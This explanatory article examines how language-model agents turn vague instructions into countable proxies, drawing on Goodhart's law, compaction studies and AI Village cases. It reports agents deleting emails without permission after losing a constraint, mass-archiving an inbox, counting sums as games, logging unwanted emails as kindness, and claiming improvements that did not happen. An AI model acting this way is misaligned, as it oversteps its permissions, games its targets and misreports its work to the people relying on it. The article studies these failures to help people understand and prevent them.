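# How language-model agents turn vague goals into measurable targets

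## Vague goals, success criteria and proxies: the basics

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to work through a task in many steps. People give agents tasks in roughly the words they would use with a colleague, such as "improve this codebase" or "grow our newsletter". Instructions like these give a direction but don't define success. Someone has to define it before the work can end, and often the agent does so itself by picking something it can count. It then works towards that count and reports it, but the count may not reflect what the person wanted.

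### The agent and its principal

The word "agent" was vague for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls gathering 211 definitions from Twitter users before he settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A language model on its own only continues the text it is given. In an agent, ordinary software called the *harness* sends the model its instruction and a list of *tools* it may request, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending an email. When the model writes a request for a tool, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again for its next request. The harness also controls when this loop stops. Because so much depends on the harness, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers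 from the company that makes Claude, treats the model and harness as one unit when measuring an agent's performance.

The conversation also serves as the agent's short-term memory, and it has a maximum length. When a long task fills it, many harnesses replace the history with a summary, which can leave out important details. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a set of teaching notes from Florida Atlantic University, gives this as the usual explanation when an agent ignores a constraint from forty steps earlier. Losing these details is a problem for vague goals because the qualifications a person adds in passing ("but don't pester people") are often the only clue to what they meant.

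The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent works. An agent may have more than one principal. Anthropic lists itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users as Claude's principals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command made up of OpenAI, developers and users. These parties can want different things from the same task. For example, a newsletter platform that charges by the size of the mailing list has a reason to favour long lists, even if the customer giving the instruction does not. Willison points out that in some systems one model sets the goal for another, so the principal's words are interpreted an extra time before the work is done.

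### From mandate to report

We will use an invented example from here on. A woman owns a newsletter with 2,000 subscribers, 400 of whom read it regularly. She tells an agent to "grow our newsletter". She has not said whether she wants more subscribers or more regular readers, and she may not have considered the question.

Her request passes through the same chain as any other delegated task. The right-hand column shows one way it could go.

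| Link | What it is | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The instruction as the principal gave it | "Grow our newsletter" |
| Success criterion | A statement of what must be true for the mandate to count as fulfilled | The list has 3,000 subscribers |
| Subgoals | Intermediate targets the agent sets itself on the way | Put a sign-up form on every page; run a prize draw |
| Actions | What the agent does with its tools | Edits the website, writes the announcement, sends it out |
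| Report | The agent's account of what it did and achieved | "The list has grown from 2,000 to 3,000" |

When damage occurs, it mostly happens between the top two rows. The mandate doesn't contain the figure 3,000 or the word "subscribers". An agent could as reasonably have written "600 people read the newsletter regularly", and every row below it would have changed. A prize draw works well for collecting addresses but is a poor way to find readers. Deleting inactive addresses makes sense if the goal is regular readers, but it lowers the subscriber count. The agent may have chosen between the two criteria many steps before the owner sees a report, and the report might not mention that there was a choice.

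The subscriber count in this example is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants that can diverge from it. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. He also separates several ways in which a proxy can differ from the value behind it, which the newsletter can illustrate. If the owner cares about both the length of the list and the number of regular readers, a count of subscribers leaves out the readers. If she adds the two figures together when one reader is worth ten idle addresses to her, she has included everything she values but given readers too little weight. If she cares only about readers, the subscriber count measures something she does not value, and is useful only as long as the two tend to rise together.

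In practice, regular readership would also be a proxy. A real owner would have to infer it from opened emails or clicked links, and she presumably wants readers for some further reason, such as income or influence. The example stipulates that 400 people read regularly so that there is a fixed fact to compare the numbers with.

### Two places where a good number can mislead

Suppose the owner receives the report in the table: 3,000 subscribers. It can mislead her in two quite different ways.

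The agent's report may misstate the measure. For example, the agent may report 3,000 newsletter subscribers when the database holds 2,600, perhaps because it counted people who filled in the form but never confirmed their address. Anthropic's guide makes the same distinction with a travel agent program. The program may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A person with access to the underlying record can catch this kind of error by checking it, without needing a view on what the flight or newsletter is for.

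Or the measure may not match the goal. In this case the database does hold 3,000 addresses and the report is accurate, but 1,000 of those people signed up to win a prize. There are still only 400 regular readers, so their share of the list has fallen from a fifth to about 13 per cent. Auditing the database won't reveal this problem. The owner has to work out what she wanted and then compare the number with that.

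*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar, well-known case from robotics. The designers of an experiment wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking up the block and placing it, which is difficult, the arm flipped it upside down, which raised its bottom face. The measurement was accurate, but the designers had left out two conditions: the red block's top should be above its bottom, and its bottom should line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once the arm has failed to meet them, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it is easy to miss one when writing the specification.

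This behaviour is called specification gaming. The more common term when discussing language models is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure in ways that do not serve its purpose. Neither term implies that the agent intended to deceive anyone, and the Lego arm plainly did not.

A good result can also score badly on a measure. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's models, failed a test problem about booking a flight because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers this a better solution for the customer, though the airline might disagree, since which solution is better depends on whom the agent is working for. The same guide describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the test looks in one particular folder, so an agent can write a good script and score zero. In the newsletter example,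 an agent that deletes 500 dead addresses and wins 100 new regular readers leaves the owner with 500 readers, but it also shrinks her list by a fifth, to 1,600 subscribers, which counts as a loss if list length is the measure.

An accurate report therefore doesn't guarantee that the measure was a good one. An agent may also overstate its subscriber count in a month when readership really did improve, so the owner needs to check the report and the measure separately.

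Much of the checking in current systems is automatic. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether an output passes. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring an output, and a *grader* is a separate model that judges the agent's work against a criterion or rubric. (Anthropic's guide uses "grader" more broadly, for any scoring method, including code and human reviewers.) Developers also use verifiers in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each attempt, and the result is the reward. All these devices test work against a criterion that somebody has already written down, so if the criterion is "3,000 subscribers", even a flawless verifier will pass an agent that reaches that number by running a prize draw.

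### Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy

The trouble with targets is much older than language models, and two names for it come up constantly.

Goodhart's law goes back to a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was following a similar sentence in Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*.

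The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of basing decisions only on quantities and treating whatever can't be measured as unimportant or nonexistent. The public-opinion researcher Daniel Yankelovich named it in a 1971 speech after Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, who used figures such as enemy body counts to judge progress in the Vietnam War.

People often use Goodhart's law and the McNamara fallacy interchangeably, but they describe problems that arise at different stages. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure once someone starts optimising for it. Before the prize draw, subscriber numbers may have been a decent guide to readership, because people mostly signed up in order to read; the draw broke that link. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they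 distinguish four mechanisms behind it. The McNamara fallacy can occur before anybody has done any work. Someone commits it by taking a goal with several parts and keeping only the parts that come with numbers.

*Measurability bias* is an agent's tendency to favour a target because it is easy to count or check, beyond what the target's link to the goal justifies. An agent that chooses subscriber numbers because the owner's income depends on them has a good reason for picking a countable target. To demonstrate bias, a researcher would have to show that the agent prefers the countable target even when a less countable one is closer to what the principal wants.

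### Why delegation needs measurable targets anyway

Agents should not avoid numbers, and they could hardly do so. Willison's definition includes a goal because the loop has to stop somewhere, and "grow our newsletter" has no stopping point, since there is always one more subscriber to find. The agent needs a more definite condition, even if it is only an unstated sense that it has done enough, and an unstated condition is the hardest kind to check.

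Good managers routinely turn vague goals into definite targets, for reasons that also apply to software. A written criterion exposes disagreements early. According to Anthropic's guide, two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how a system should handle unusual cases, and writing tests forces a team to specify what success means. The guide considers a test task good if two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. "Grow our newsletter" fails that standard, while "six hundred regular readers by the end of June" comes close to meeting it, provided there is an agreed way of counting readers. A criterion also lets someone other than the worker judge the work. This matters more with an agent than with an employee because, as Willison argues, software cannot take responsibility for a bad outcome, so a person has to answer for it and needs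 something to check the work against.

Neth's paper is mostly a case against maximising proxies, but he grants that they help people decide when the true values are too complicated to measure. He asks when maximising a proxy does harm, and gives a small numerical example. Two things are valuable, *x* and *y*, and total value is their sum. Resources are limited so that 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> may not exceed 20, which means each further unit of either uses more resources than the last. The best combination within this limit is about 3.32 of each, for a total of roughly 6.64. If only *x* is measurable and someone maximises it, they end up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, for a total of about 4.25.

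Whether this leaves them worse off depends on where they started. If they started with 3 of each, a total of 6, they have lost a good deal. If they started with 2 of each, a total of 4, they are slightly better off, even though they have wiped out everything they did not measure. Starting from 3 of each, they have some unused budget, so a moderate push on the proxy helps: they can raise *x* to about 3.58 without reducing *y*, which brings the total to nearly 6.6. Beyond that point, every increase in *x* reduces *y*, and pushing *x* to its limit leaves them with a lower total than they started with.

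Neth's more familiar example is a university department that counts publications. At first, counting improves the department's research. But because its members have limited time and are judged only by the count, they later start submitting many variations of the same paper to journals.

This suggests that people delegating to an agent are safer giving it a target with a stopping point than telling it to get as much as possible, and that their instructions should at least mention what the target leaves unmeasured. It also shifts the debate from whether to have measurable targets to which target to use, who chooses it and how anyone checks the result. The newsletter owner could write down "600 regular readers, and I don't mind if the list gets shorter", which would remove most of the agent's reason to run a prize draw. If she leaves the choice to the agent, she is relying on its guess about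 a preference she has never stated.

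## How an agent gets from a vague instruction to a work plan

A typical agent reads the instruction, restates it, splits it into tasks and decides how it will know that each task is done. It then starts work and revises the list as results come in. Not every agent takes these steps separately. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) distinguishes implicit planning, where the model works out only its next step on each pass through the agent loop, from explicit planning, where it writes out several steps, carries them out and may revise them. If the newsletter agent writes an explicit plan, the owner can at least read its targets. Otherwise she has to infer them from what it did.

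### From the instruction to a task list

The harness puts a *system prompt* before the owner's words, containing standing instructions from whoever configured the agent. If the newsletter platform's system prompt describes a "subscriber growth assistant", the model already has subscribers as a unit of growth when it reads "grow our newsletter".

Models differ in whether they follow the system prompt or the user message when the two conflict. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit in the system prompt and to minimise emissions in a user message. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did not.

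Small gaps in the wording matter too. Menon and colleagues compared two system prompts that differed only in whether they stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including shares it already held. GPT-5-mini pursued the goal consistently when the prompt included this requirement and struggled when it didn't, though most other models' behavior changed little. The agents may have been unsure what the prompt meant, or may have interpreted the omission to suit a preference they already had. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could apply to an agent that reads "grow" as "get more subscribers".

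The agent may next restate the task in its own words. The best evidence on how this goes wrong comes from later in a run, when a model summarises the work so far. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes a user who told an agent to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a to-do item about sending the list of films, and the agent then sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend had not asked for. The new wording was easier to act on because the agent no longer had to find out what the friend wanted. An agent could plausibly simplify a task in the same way when it first restates it, for example by changing "grow our newsletter" to "increase subscribers", although Min and Chen studied only summaries.

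Splitting the task into a list also favours countable things, since a list works best with items that someone can finish. The agent can tick off "add a sign-up form to every page", but there is no obvious moment to tick off "make the newsletter worth reading". The number of ticks then becomes a measure of progress. This is an inference from the format of task lists. Upreti and colleagues say evaluators should measure plan-following, but their paper is conceptual and contains no experiment on which items agents write.

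### A check for each item

The agent relies on its tools to check an item. A mailing-list service can return the number of addresses, opened emails and clicks, but not whether readers found the last issue worthwhile. The agent could read their replies or ask the owner, but this takes more steps and ends in a judgement that someone might dispute. A count is usually the easiest check available, so the agent has a reason to use it even if it has no general preference for numbers.

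The loop also needs a criterion for stopping, which may or may not be a number. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the software developer Armin Ronacher describes a second loop that programmers increasingly run around the agent. When the agent reports that it has finished, the harness either accepts the result or sends the agent back to work. According to Ronacher, the harness only needs a signal useful enough to drive another attempt, and many successful systems get this signal from another language model acting as a judge. A user can also set a stopping condition in words.

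Repeating the loop can magnify a narrow reading of the task, whatever the signal is. Ronacher finds that current models tend to notice a local failure in a program and add a local defence against it. If each pass adds another, the program appears more robust but becomes harder to understand. This is his experience as a developer rather than a measurement, but it suggests how an agent can complete every item on its list and still leave the codebase worse.

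Finally, the agent will have to report on its work, and "I added twelve forms and gained 1,000 subscribers" is more convincing than "I rewrote the introduction and I think it's better". Min and Chen found a small hint of this pressure to have something to report in five failed runs where a summary added a deliverable that the task didn't call for. In one run, the task was to refund a payment, but the summary added a to-do item about reporting the resulting transaction. The agent finished by submitting the number 8217, although the task called for no answer. Because the agent was following the summary, the example doesn't establish that it was trying to have something to report.

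### The key that opened nothing

An agent may also adopt a subgoal because it looks like progress. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as a grid of text characters, with the walls, the goal and its own position all visible, and moved one square at a time. The researchers ran about 100 attempts in each condition, each limited to 30 moves.

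| Maze | Agent picked up the key | Agent reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and the key opens it | 100% | 100% |
| The door is gone but the key remains | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two-route mazes without a key | – | 75.5% |

The agent had no trouble getting the key when it needed it. When there was no door, it usually ignored the key, but three quarters of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. When two routes were equally good, it favoured the one with the key. An agent indifferent to keys might take each route about half the time, although a habit such as moving right before moving down could also produce an uneven split.

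It is less clear that the key did any harm. Success rates in the two-route mazes differ by about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Arghal and colleagues report no significance test for the difference.

They conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress the association when the task makes it irrelevant. The pull towards the key is documented, but this explanation is not. They also trained a separate program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, the map it seemed to be using in ordinary mazes without keys. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Detours are therefore hard to interpret, because many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were.

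A subscriber count could act like the useless key, since much writing about newsletters treats it as a sign of success. But the key is an object rather than a number, and the agent had a precise goal that it nearly always reached in the mazes where the door was gone. The experiment makes it plausible that agents spend effort on familiar signs of progress that don't serve the task. It doesn't estimate how often larger models would do so in office work, or test measurability bias.

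### When notes become instructions

A long run gives the agent many more chances to change its target. According to *Slipstream* (2026), harnesses often replace the full history with a summary, which engineers call *compaction*, well before the context is full, because models tend to perform worse with very long contexts.

A summary of this kind is also a plan. *CompactionRL* (2026) lists what it should contain, including the original goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent systems and found that 21 request decisions or next steps. They then examined the summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in the format of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, during 270 runs of simulated everyday tasks. They checked whether tool output or the previous summary supported each entry.

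Up to 67.7 per cent of the open to-do items had no such support. This is an upper bound because the automated judge tended to mark too many entries as unsupported. Across all types of entry, unsupported ones were correct about as often as supported ones. But the model had written the unsupported to-do items itself, and after compaction the agent could not distinguish them from established facts. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items carried over into the next summary, where the model wrote new ones, so the agent's targets kept changing.

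Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent failed by acting on a particular entry in the summary, and in 15 of those, a constraint had been reworded in the entry so that its meaning changed. The agent could see the original instruction throughout, but that was not enough to prevent the failures. These counts are fragile because nine of the failures came from variants of one task, language models did the annotation, and the researchers set very small context limits to force frequent compaction. Their intervention provides firmer evidence. Automatically deleting unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark.

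OpenClaw gives numbers an advantage over judgements in such notes. Its format has a section for exact identifiers, such as dates, file paths and ID numbers, which the model must copy literally. These made up more than half of the 26,881 entries. The software then checks that the identifiers are present, but for constraints it only checks that the section heading exists. A program can easily confirm that a date has survived, but it is much harder to confirm that an instruction like "don't pester people" has. Still, an ID number is not a performance target, and Min and Chen did not compare how well numbers and judgements survive.

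### What the summaries lose

Qualifications like "don't pester people" often disappear when an agent's context is compacted into a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had dropped the restriction in 28 of those. In one of them, which the researchers show in full, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13.

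This experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model much weaker than frontier models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that the goal mostly survives compaction. They also examined 44 real coding sessions where users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone.

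An agent can lose more of its instructions as it repeatedly summarises its work. In one benchmark, Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, so a better-worded prompt may not be enough to preserve them. Salle and colleagues hypothesise that a model summarises what it needs to continue, and it can continue without knowing the rules. They also found that cheating began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

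In the newsletter example, an agent is therefore likely to keep the instruction to "grow" over a long run but may lose "don't pester people". It would then have one less reason to reject a prize draw.

### Temporary targets that outlast their purpose

Targets can also shift without any summary, when an agent spends a long time on an intermediate step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in an earlier version of the investment simulation. They gave agents a lasting goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in a portfolio, but told them to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. All four models, which date from 2024, drifted further from the lasting goal when the profit phase was longer. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly repeat earlier patterns of action as the context grows, but they make no claims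 about the models' internal states.

The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested did better. They consistently recognised when the temporary phase had ended, and most then drifted little. They were less reliable when they took over a run that the weaker GPT-4o-mini had started. After a long temporary phase of buying low-emission shares, most put new money into profitable companies, as instructed, but didn't sell the shares left over from the earlier target. A newsletter agent could similarly start writing for readers but leave the prize draw running. These experiments show that old targets can persist, but not that agents prefer countable targets, since profit and emissions are both numbers.

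*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in long conversations and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

A user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a much worse case in a forum post, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*. The agent began with a concrete aim, made a plan and wrote tests. It then had other agents review the work, and they found minor internal problems. After each compaction, the agent seemed to focus on these recent findings instead of the original aim. It fixed them, reported more passing tests and sent the work for another review, but the application still failed when the user ran it. The user counted 912 compactions across 15 task files but could not publish the histories, so others cannot confirm what caused the loop.

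People delegating long tasks can keep their instructions and conditions outside the summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts a user's constraints and attaches them to each new summary. It preserved over 90 per cent of the constraints, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary compaction. The newsletter owner could do something similar by putting her conditions in a separate note that the harness adds after every compaction. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 sessions despite a fresh reminder, which suggests that she should also restrict what her own agent can send or delete without her approval.

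## Which targets agents choose when the choice is left to them

An agent that retains its instructions over a long run still has to choose a target. Most of the evidence on how agents choose comes from individual cases, which people tend to write up because something went wrong. These cases show what agents sometimes do, but they are weak evidence of how often agents do it.

### Two hundred rounds of improvement

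In December 2025, a developer told a coding agent 200 times to improve the quality of a codebase and forbade it to ask questions (Gricha, 2025, *The highest quality codebase*). The codebase grew from about 20,000 lines of TypeScript to 84,000, and the number of automated tests rose from about 700 to 5,369. But the agent neglected the most important tests, the end-to-end tests, which run the whole application the way a user would.

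The instruction didn't mention lines or tests. A test count is an attractive measure of quality because each test clearly passes or fails, and a program that passes thousands of tests looks reliable. But tests of small parts can all pass while the application fails, as the Codex user with the 912 compactions complained.

However, the totals don't show that the agent was trying to raise them. They would have grown under almost any reading of "improve" that involves adding things. The loop also favoured additions, since an agent that found little wrong in round 50 was given the same instruction again in round 51. Repeated requests can still be useful, as asking a chatbot several times for "better" code can produce a program that runs many times faster, though with elaborate features nobody needed.

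### Counting kindness by the Sent folder

AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents their own computers, email accounts and a shared chat, and sets them a new goal every week or so. For Christmas week 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. In their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers asked for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" and said the agents should get confirmation that each act was appreciated "for it to count".

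At least some of the agents measured their progress by counting the emails they had sent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, extracted the logs behind one of these emails. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a thank-you note to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, after finding his email address in a public code repository. It then checked that it had clicked "Send", that Gmail had displayed its "Message sent" notice, and that the Sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59. It logged the act as complete and started looking for its next recipient. None of these checks measured whether Pike appreciated the note, and he turned out to be furious.

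Another agent, GPT-5.2, put "no reply needed" in the subject line of its note to The Carpentries, an educational non-profit. That may have been considerate, but it made the non-profit less likely to send the required confirmation.

According to AI Digest's account of the week, the agents had claimed 157 acts by Christmas Day and received one confirmed positive response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors. The logs Willison published are enough to confirm the rule Opus used for counting, but not the total.

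An agent can send an email on its own and count it immediately, while a grateful reply confirming an act of kindness depends on somebody else and may never come. Replies are as easy to count as sent emails, so measurability alone doesn't explain the agent's choice. Opus logged its first three acts of the day at 10:14, 10:28 and 10:43, a pace it could not have kept up if it had waited for people to answer.

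### Targets that came with the instruction

Earlier that month the organisers had suggested a side-quest of reaching "inbox zero", an empty inbox. Their message, in AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), mentioned that some agents had emails from people who wanted to get in touch. Tekofsky, one of the organisers, writes in the review *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini 3 Pro completed an inbox-zero goal by archiving every email at once. This emptied the inbox without answering anybody. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 approached the side-quest by building systems to track their contacts.

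The principal chose the proxy here, so mass archiving is an example of reward hacking rather than of an agent choosing its own countable target. It does show that agents given the same instructions can weigh the reason behind them differently.

For two weeks in November 2025, the organisers asked the agents to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents built a working game and sent between 120 and 150 emails to promote it, according to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, another model-written summary. They tracked how many emails bounced and drew up an "Email Reliability Matrix" of which kinds of address worked. None of the 60 emails to healthcare organisations bounced, while 6 of the 29 to technology and gaming contacts did. The agents reported a click-through rate of 29 per cent from the healthcare emails. By the end, the game had received about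 25 visitors.

On the last day, the agents discovered that the game's share button copied a player's result without a link to the game. Wordle-style games spread when players post their results, so this fault mattered far more than the bounce rate. The agents fixed it and detected the first visit from a shared link about 50 minutes later.

"Popular" is not an especially vague goal, and visitors are as easy to count as bounced emails. The agents had the visitor count but still spent much of their effort on figures closer to the work they were already doing, so they didn't neglect the real goal because they lacked a way to measure it.

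### How to tell bias from its rivals

The cases above are consistent with measurability bias, but the wording may have suggested a count, the agent may have lacked the skill to pursue the real goal, or the countable target may have been a sensible choice. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by changing one factor at a time.

| Explanation | What to change or measure | What to expect if it is right |
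|---|---|---|
| The wording invited a count | Remove phrases such as "as many as you can" | The agent stops chasing the count |
| The agent lacked the skill | Assign the neglected work directly | The agent does that work badly |
| The proxy was reasonable | Measure the goal separately | The goal improves along with the count |
| Measurability bias | Give the agent a tool that counts what it neglected | The agent moves its effort there |

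The last test needs a control. If the newsletter owner installs a tool that counts regular readers, the agent may reasonably take it as a hint about what she wants, which would not be bias. The researcher could also install a counter for something irrelevant, such as the number of words in each issue. An agent that starts trying to change the word count for no reason would be behaving like the model that favoured the route with the useless key.

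#### Did the wording invite a count?

In the kindness case, the wording of the goal plainly encouraged counting. The organisers asked for "as many as you can" by the end of the week, which rewarded speed, and told ten agents to pursue many directions in parallel. But in the same message they asked for wonderful acts and for confirmation, and the logs show that Opus 4.5 acted on the request for quantity and left out the condition on what counted. The wording explains why the agents counted something, but not why they counted sent emails.

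In June 2026, the AI Village organisers split the agents into two teams, which allows a rough comparison. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that one team had the goal in that title and the other had to beat as many games as it could, with credit for how impressive the games were. The games team wrote programs that did sums in a loop and counted each sum as a completed game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed two million completions. An organiser then pointed out that arithmetic was neither impressive nor a video game.

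The other team built a free website of first-aid instructions on fourteen topics, including choking, burns and strokes, which people could use offline or print. One agent proposed publishing Spanish, French and Hindi versions to reach 2.4 billion more people. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the supposed translations were the original English text with a language label in front, and the team did not publish them. When an organiser asked the agents to reassess every hour whether their approach was working, they answered that the site's measured reach was about zero.

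That was a very good response to a tempting number. The team with "as many" in its goal pursued a count, while the team without it rejected one. But the teams also contained different models, which the organisers had labelled "best" and "rest", so the difference may be due as much to the agents as to the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the agents that did the calculations, wrote the summary. Even the first-aid team kept adding features to a site that almost nobody had found.

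#### Did the agents lack the skill?

The missing link in the share button looks like an ordinary oversight, and agents that can't find an audience may keep adjusting their emails because they can't think of anything better. In the Hacker News discussion of Gricha's experiment, one programmer wrote that Claude was good at specific analysis but bad at open-ended problems, and that when asked how to improve something, it rarely got beyond the basics an automatic style checker would suggest. That is one person's impression, but a small study, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), found somewhat similar behavior. When an agent had to generate its own goals, it repeated tasks and was sensitive to how the prompt was worded.

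Lack of skill does not seem to fully explain this behaviour, because not all of the more capable models have stopped it. Tekofsky reports that o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, regularly abandoned assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and that the later GPT-5.2 has not done so. But Claude Opus 4.5, which sent the email to Pike, was among the most effective agents of that year. Lack of skill is an even weaker explanation for the games team, which had been doing sums although it was able to play the games. After the organiser's correction, it brought its total to sixteen distinct completed games, including several text adventures with a full score.

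#### Was the proxy reasonable?

More tests are often a good thing. *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, is a maintainer's account of running an open-source project, KubeStellar Console, with coding agents. Its tests had come to exercise 91 per cent of the code, and 32 sets of tests ran every night. Over 82 days the project accepted about 81 per cent of proposed changes, and bug reports from users led to finished fixes in roughly half an hour.

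This project looks similar to the codebase that grew to 5,369 tests, but here the maintainer began by writing down the corrections he kept having to make. The agents were therefore working towards tests that reflected one person's experience of what went wrong. He credits the improvement to what the project measured rather than to a better model. His evidence is limited because acceptance rates and repair times are themselves proxies, he is reporting on his own project, and there is no similar project without the tests to compare it with.

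#### A preference for things the agent can finish

Some cases from the AI Village fit none of these explanations well, not even measurability bias. In spring 2025 the agents' goal was to raise as much money as possible for charity, and few goals are easier to measure. They raised $1,984, but AI Digest's timeline describes them as prone to writing coordination documents instead of fundraising. The habit was common enough that when agents were later free to pick their own goals, AI Digest used the opening message to ask them to choose something that didn't involve documents or spreadsheets.

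In many of these cases, agents may be drawn to targets they can finish without anyone else, rather than to targets that are easy to count. An agent can write a document, send an email, get a test to pass or complete a sum alone, and see that it is done. An agent that favoured whatever was easiest to count should have watched the donations. This explanation is inferred from a handful of anecdotes, but it gives a different prediction from measurability bias. If it is right, a tool that counts regular readers wouldn't help much, because the agent would still have to wait weeks for the readers to appear.

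### Evidence from controlled studies

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of which goals models pick. It adapts a game in which players choose one of six potions to brew and then guess its recipe. Some recipes need two ingredients in the right order and others need four. Players learn after each attempt whether they succeeded. They have 144 turns, may choose any potion each time, and then take a surprise test on all six. The experiment compared 50 runs of each of five models with 175 people.

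People chose the easier, two-ingredient potions 61 per cent of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3 32B chose them more often. Most models were also more likely than people to pick the same potion again. GPT-5 and Qwen3 scored higher than people while they were choosing their own goals, then did much worse on the surprise test because they kept repeating recipes they already knew. Asking models to reason step by step reduced that drop somewhat, but most of the pattern remained.

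Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It chose easy potions about as often as people did and scored almost perfectly on the test. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated training might produce more human-like choices.

They compare the repetition to reward hacking. That seems a little harsh, since nobody had told the players to learn every recipe, and brewing the same potion 100 times broke no rule. A more serious limitation here is that the game reports success equally clearly for every potion, so the experiment separates easy goals from hard ones but not countable goals from uncountable ones. It supports the idea that some models drift towards what they can already complete.

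Agents given no task don't reliably choose something to count. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that they built projects, studied their own workings or philosophised, and that the mix differed between models. In the AI Village's week of self-chosen goals, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both took up philosophical correspondence with people. AI Digest's *Test your game to make it as fun and functional* (2026) reports that when the organisers asked in March 2026 for a role-playing game that was "as fun and functional" as possible, one team worked on a coherent fantasy world. The other team added systems such as achievements and factions, which, unlike coherence, are obvious things to count.

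Park and Choi's (2026) pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, comes closer to testing whether it matters that success can be checked. An agent worked repeatedly on an open-ended task, while simulated users, hidden from the agent, determined whether each change had helped. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56 per cent of them the measured result had stayed the same or got worse. Even a separate model that read the full work and its history approved many changes that had made the result worse. The same model made no such mistakes on another task, where the work itself showed whether it met the specification.

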